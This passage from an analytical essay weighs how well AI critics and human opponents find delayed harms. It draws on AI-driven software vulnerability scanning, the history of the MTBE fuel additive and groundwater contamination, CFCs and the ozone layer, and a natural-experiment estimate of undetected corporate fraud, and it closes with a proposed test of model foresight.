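Researchers who study reviewers' criticisms can usually only compare one list of criticisms with another. But anyone who suspects a flaw in a computer program can run the program to check, so software offers the strongest evidence that AI systems can find real faults that nobody planted. For delayed harms, the best evidence comes from historical cases in which the opponents were companies, lobbyists and regulators.

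### Thousands of software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months. On CyberGym, an academic test of the same skill, the share of flaws that language models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

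The real flaws among these candidates were findable harms. The code was public, so anyone with enough skill and patience could have found them earlier.

This search had three advantages that a critic of the hospital schedule lacks. It was fairly clear what counted as a security flaw, and the evidence was in the code. A tester can also often confirm a suspected flaw by running the program, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

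Even so, Anthropic could not review candidates as fast as its scans found them. The scans were producing nearly 5,000 a month, but Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 in total by hand, or roughly 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years even if the scans stopped.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 1,654 as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn and only 217 as fixed. Anthropic put its rate of true findings at 94.2%, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

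Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of it is justified. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The number of fixes is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it depends on how much time maintainers have. The curl result is more troubling because those maintainers know their program better than anyone, but 34 reports about one project are a small sample. The result also suggests that people can disagree about what counts as a flaw even in a field with fairly clear definitions.

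An AI critic could probably list dozens of possible harms for the hospital schedule just as easily, but the judge could not check them by running a program.

### How MTBE got into petrol and then into wells

MTBE, short for methyl tertiary-butyl ether, is a liquid that American oil companies began adding to petrol in 1979. It stopped engines from knocking, as lead had done before regulators began phasing lead out, and it later helped petrol burn more cleanly. MTBE dissolves easily in water, moves quickly through the ground and breaks down slowly, so when petrol leaks from a buried tank, it is much more likely than the other ingredients to reach a well. Some people can taste it at two micrograms per litre.

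McGarity's *MTBE: A Precautionary Tale* (2004) describes in detail what followed. In 1995, Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in its drinking-water wells and soon had to close an entire wellfield. By 1999, the US Geological Survey was reporting MTBE in 27% of the groundwater it tested in cities that used a lot of the additive. California's governor ordered a ban that March.

McGarity relies heavily on documents from lawsuits against oil companies, and a plaintiffs' law firm helped gather them. The selection may therefore favour the case against the industry, but the dates of the memos and minutes are still informative.

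| Date | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 1973 | An Exxon study describes underground leaks at service stations as a growing concern |
| February 1979 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows MTBE in petrol without considering groundwater |
| About 1980 | MTBE turns up in large petrol leaks in New Jersey and Maryland |
| August 1984 | A committee of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, hears that groundwater contamination is one reason for increasing concern about such additives |
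| April 1985 | An Exxon engineer warns a marketing manager about how MTBE behaves in groundwater |
| December 1986 | An EPA official raises the risk to groundwater at a public meeting |
| March 1988 | The EPA and five oil companies agree on safety tests, none of them environmental |
| 1990 | Congress requires cleaner petrol in the most polluted cities, and no speaker in either chamber mentions MTBE in groundwater |

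The kind of harm changed over this period. When the EPA first ordered reductions in lead in the early 1970s, American refiners were not yet considering MTBE, so the agency could hardly have foreseen MTBE contamination.

By 1979, oil companies could have foreseen that MTBE would contaminate groundwater. An engineer at ARCO, the first American company to make MTBE for petrol, later testified that any chemical engineer would know it dissolves in water. Oil companies also knew that their tanks leaked. Connecting these two facts takes one step, as does connecting surgeons' training to their retirement. However, refining departments chose the additive, while marketing departments dealt with the tanks. McGarity believes that the marketing staff must have made the connection by then, but the documents show this only for later years.

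The legal question was also too narrow to reveal the harm. ARCO had to show that MTBE would not damage the equipment that controls a car's exhaust. It did, so the law required the EPA to grant permission. A critic arguing about that question would have had as little reason to mention wells as the hospital's critic has to mention training when the question is only about waiting times.

By the mid-1980s the industry was withholding what it knew. In 1986, when a federal committee was deciding which chemicals needed safety tests, ARCO told it that losses of MTBE from leaking tanks would be "extremely small". The American Petroleum Institute's own toxicology group had suggested testing MTBE in drinking water, but the industry had repeatedly refused.

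But at the public meeting in December 1986, the EPA's project manager raised groundwater contamination as a concern and pointed out that about 30% of the country's 700,000 underground petrol tanks were leaking. ARCO's representatives replied that there was very little cause for concern. No one had done the tests needed to prove them wrong. The agreement that followed in 1988 mainly covered the effects of breathing MTBE and required very little testing of the effects of drinking it.

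This part of the story is especially discouraging for debate because the critic had found the harm. The EPA needed data to show that the danger was serious, and the companies that could have produced the data argued that the danger was too small to justify the expense. McGarity thinks a lack of political will mattered more than a lack of knowledge. Staff in the EPA's chemicals office knew about the leaking tanks, and staff in its tanks office knew that petrol contained MTBE. Yet the tank rules of September 1988 allowed single-walled tanks, partly on the grounds that existing methods could clean up petrol leaks, although those methods work much less well on MTBE.

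Each side also left the weighing of risks to the other. A lawyer later asked an ARCO executive whether the company had weighed cleaner air against the danger to groundwater. The executive answered that "it would have been presumptuous of us to do that", because it was the EPA's job. But the EPA depended on the companies for much of its information.

### What MTBE's rivals argued about

MTBE's main competitor was ethanol, which American producers make mostly from maize. In 1990, three senators from farming states, Tom Daschle, Bob Dole and Tom Harkin, proposed requiring petrol in the most polluted cities to contain a minimum amount of oxygen, which either additive could supply. Roll Call's *Inside the MTBE Fracas* (2004) describes the proposal as originally a way to help maize growers. *Testimony of Jack Huggins*, a later statement in support of ethanol, also lists farm income and energy security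 among the main reasons Congress approved the proposal.

The ethanol producers therefore had money at stake and powerful allies in the Senate. They could also have learned about the contamination. *Congressional Action to Mandate Use of MTBE In Spite of Known Risks* (Neff, 2005) notes that the EPA had been following cases of MTBE in groundwater in Maine, North Carolina, New Jersey and New Hampshire. In early 1988 it put MTBE on a list of priority substances for drinking water. Researchers had already presented a paper on MTBE as a groundwater contaminant in 1986, at a conference the American Petroleum Institute helped organise.

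The senators argued about air pollution instead. Blending ethanol into petrol can make the fuel evaporate more easily and add to smog, and Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey wanted a lower oxygen requirement so that refiners could use MTBE and avoid this problem. Sixty-nine senators backed the proposal in a procedural vote, and the Senate then passed it by voice vote. According to McGarity, MTBE's effect on groundwater did not come up in either chamber's debates.

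Ethanol's supporters may not have known about MTBE's special risks. McGarity suggests this explanation for environmental groups, which demanded double-walled tanks in 1988 without mentioning those risks, even though doing so would have strengthened their case.

They may also have had little to gain from attacking MTBE. Harkin presented the proposal as opening a market for ethanol, MTBE and a third additive, ETBE. Neff says that other senators joined the negotiations to make sure refiners could use MTBE as well as ethanol. The proposal's advocates conceded that refiners could not use ethanol where it added to smog, which left MTBE or a similar additive as the only choice there. An attack on MTBE could have defeated the bill. It could also have damaged ETBE, which is made from ethanol and is chemically similar enough to MTBE that it might spread through groundwater in much the same way. If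 so, both sides' products shared part of the harm, and rivals have little reason to raise a harm they share.

If this second explanation is right, the 1990 debate is a weak test of AI debate, because the supposed opponents were working together to pass a law. A critic rewarded only for defeating MTBE would have had more reason to look for the contamination.

The rivalry soon became more direct when the EPA ordered renewable fuels, mainly ethanol, to supply 30% of the oxygen in the new petrol, and two oil industry groups sued to stop it (Crow, 1994, *Watching Government Oxygenates Stir Legal Scuffle*). An ethanol producer now stood to gain a great deal by discrediting MTBE. In Miller's *The Affects on the Demand for Renewable Fuels* (2000), a renewable-fuel executive told a Senate committee that MTBE was present in groundwater throughout the United States, but this was in April 2000, a year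 after California had ordered its ban. Others in the ethanol industry may have given earlier warnings, but if so, refiners still used MTBE widely until cities found it in their water.

The owners of the threatened wells took part in none of the decisions McGarity examines. McGarity argues that this is a general weakness of relying on competing interest groups. When a harm takes years to appear, the people who will suffer do not yet know they have an interest to defend. An AI critic could do better, because designers can reward it for arguing for people who have not organised, such as the patients who will need an operation in ten years.

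An objection in 1990 might not have changed much. MTBE was already the fastest-growing chemical in the world by March of that year, before the law passed, although Neff believes the law greatly increased its use. The industry also disputes how much harm MTBE did, and points out that California found measurable amounts in only 1.9% of its public water systems. In *Exxon v. City of New York*, Clement, Tripp and Potenza (2014) argued on Exxon's behalf that the company had no safer, feasible way to comply with the law at the time. A federal appeals court had already upheld a $104.69 million judgment against oil companies for contaminating New York City's wells (ELR, *In re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Products Liability Litigation*, 2013).

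### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

A better opponent would not have helped when manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. These gases were not flammable or very poisonous, so they were much safer in a kitchen than the ammonia and sulphur dioxide that many refrigerators then used.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The reactions leave each chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later.

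The damage CFCs do to the ozone layer was unforeseeable when companies adopted them. Scientists did not yet know how chlorine destroys ozone, and they had no instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the air. An opponent in 1930 could have warned that such long-lasting gases might do something unexpected high in the atmosphere, but that warning would have applied equally well to any other stable gas, and a judge could have done little with it.

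The main advantage of CFCs was that they barely react with anything. This made them safe indoors, but it also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer. They would have done very well on ordinary safety tests.

By the early 1970s, scientists had the measurements and chemistry they needed to find the harm. Molina and Rowland, who found it, were university researchers with no rival refrigerant to sell. A single debate in 1930 would have missed the harm, but if manufacturers had repeated the debate every ten years, they would have had a reasonable chance of finding it in the 1970s, provided the debaters followed atmospheric chemistry. Likewise, a hospital that debates its schedule only once can use only what people know on that day.

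### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

Histories like these show how opponents can miss a harm, but not how often they do. Corporate fraud is a rare case where that rate has been measured. Many people gain by exposing fraud, including short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud these people miss.

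Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, so the three economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms, as a natural experiment. Andersen audited the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's other clients, and Andersen soon collapsed. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems, as did journalists and short sellers.

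Suppose that Andersen's clients had committed fraud no more often than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Then

*share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients.*

The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and that came to light by the end of 2003, so companies could not have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny. For accounting errors serious enough to require a correction, leaving out clerical slips, the published totals imply that about 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the others (4.9%) had problems exposed. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 34%. Three other measures gave estimates between 29% and 52%:

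| Measure of misconduct | Cases exposed | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors brought to light | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US financial regulator | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer to combine the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to find those problems. The combined detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

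Dyck and colleagues used eight indicators of fraud to check whether Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, as a bad auditor's clients might be. They found no sign that these clients were worse overall than other companies between 1998 and 2000. Earlier research had found more manipulation of earnings among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but restricting the comparison to Texas did not change the result.

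The rates in the two groups were not significantly different between 2004 and 2006. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, former Andersen clients should have had fewer problems left to find in those years, and so a lower rate.

If the new auditors missed some fraud, the true detection rate is lower than 33%, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound. But a nervous new auditor might have demanded corrections to doubtful accounts that a calmer one would reasonably have accepted, which would make normal detection look worse than it is. The fraud cases were allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. The 29% estimate depends on only about seven cases among Andersen's former clients.

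Even with these uncertainties, most fraud apparently stays hidden in normal times. This is sobering because fraud is a withheld harm: somebody in the company usually knows about it, and the rewards for exposing it can be large. More encouragingly, the extra scrutiny in the experiment uncovered about three times as much fraud. Suspicion helped people decide where to look, much as hints about the kind of flaw helped the models in the tests by Ebadian and colleagues.

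*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), an earlier study of large American companies by the same economists, found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing fraud than investors, auditors or the financial regulator. People were significantly more likely to expose fraud if they had inside information or could earn money by doing so. A critic trained through self-play resembles an employee more than a short seller, because it shares the proposer's knowledge. It should therefore do better than 33% on withheld harms if it can put that knowledge into words and persuade the judge. The fraud estimate is a much weaker guide to harms that nobody has thought of, because a fraud leaves false accounts for an investigator to find.

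### How to test foresight directly

The most direct test would be to give a language model only what people knew at a certain date, ask it to list the harms a decision might cause, and compare the list with what happened. None of the studies described so far used this test.

MTBE would make a good test case. A researcher could train one model only on text from before February 1979 and another on text up to March 1990, which would include the conference paper and the EPA's drinking-water list, then ask each to criticise ARCO's request. If only the second model found the harm, it would probably have needed someone else to notice the contamination first. Neither model could remember what happened in Santa Monica, but both might be less capable than current models because they would have much less text to learn from.

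The researcher would also have to word the question carefully. Almost any model told that an additive dissolves in water, resists decay, tastes terrible and will sit in tanks, 30% of which leak, would predict contaminated wells. In 1979 the question was about car exhausts, and the difficulty was thinking of the tanks at all. A summary written with hindsight would remove that difficulty by mentioning them.

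A fair test would need some additives that caused no trouble, and would count false warnings as well as correct ones.

It should also include harms that people caught early, which famous failures leave out. Suppose opponents foresee and prevent 90 of every 100 serious delayed harms. Historians will write about the other ten, and their readers could easily conclude that opponents always fail. McGarity's account includes a harm that was caught early. In 1978, the EPA ordered refiners to stop treating unleaded petrol with an additive called MMT, which improved the fuel but interfered with the equipment that cleans car exhaust. Few people remember MMT, because the EPA stopped its use before it could do much damage.

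The record also leaves out harms that nobody has recognised yet, which makes opponents look better than they are. Nobody knows which of these two gaps is larger, so we cannot calculate a success rate from MTBE and CFCs. A researcher could estimate one better by taking every fuel additive that the EPA considered in a given decade, whether or not it later became notorious, and checking which of its eventual harms anyone had raised at the time.
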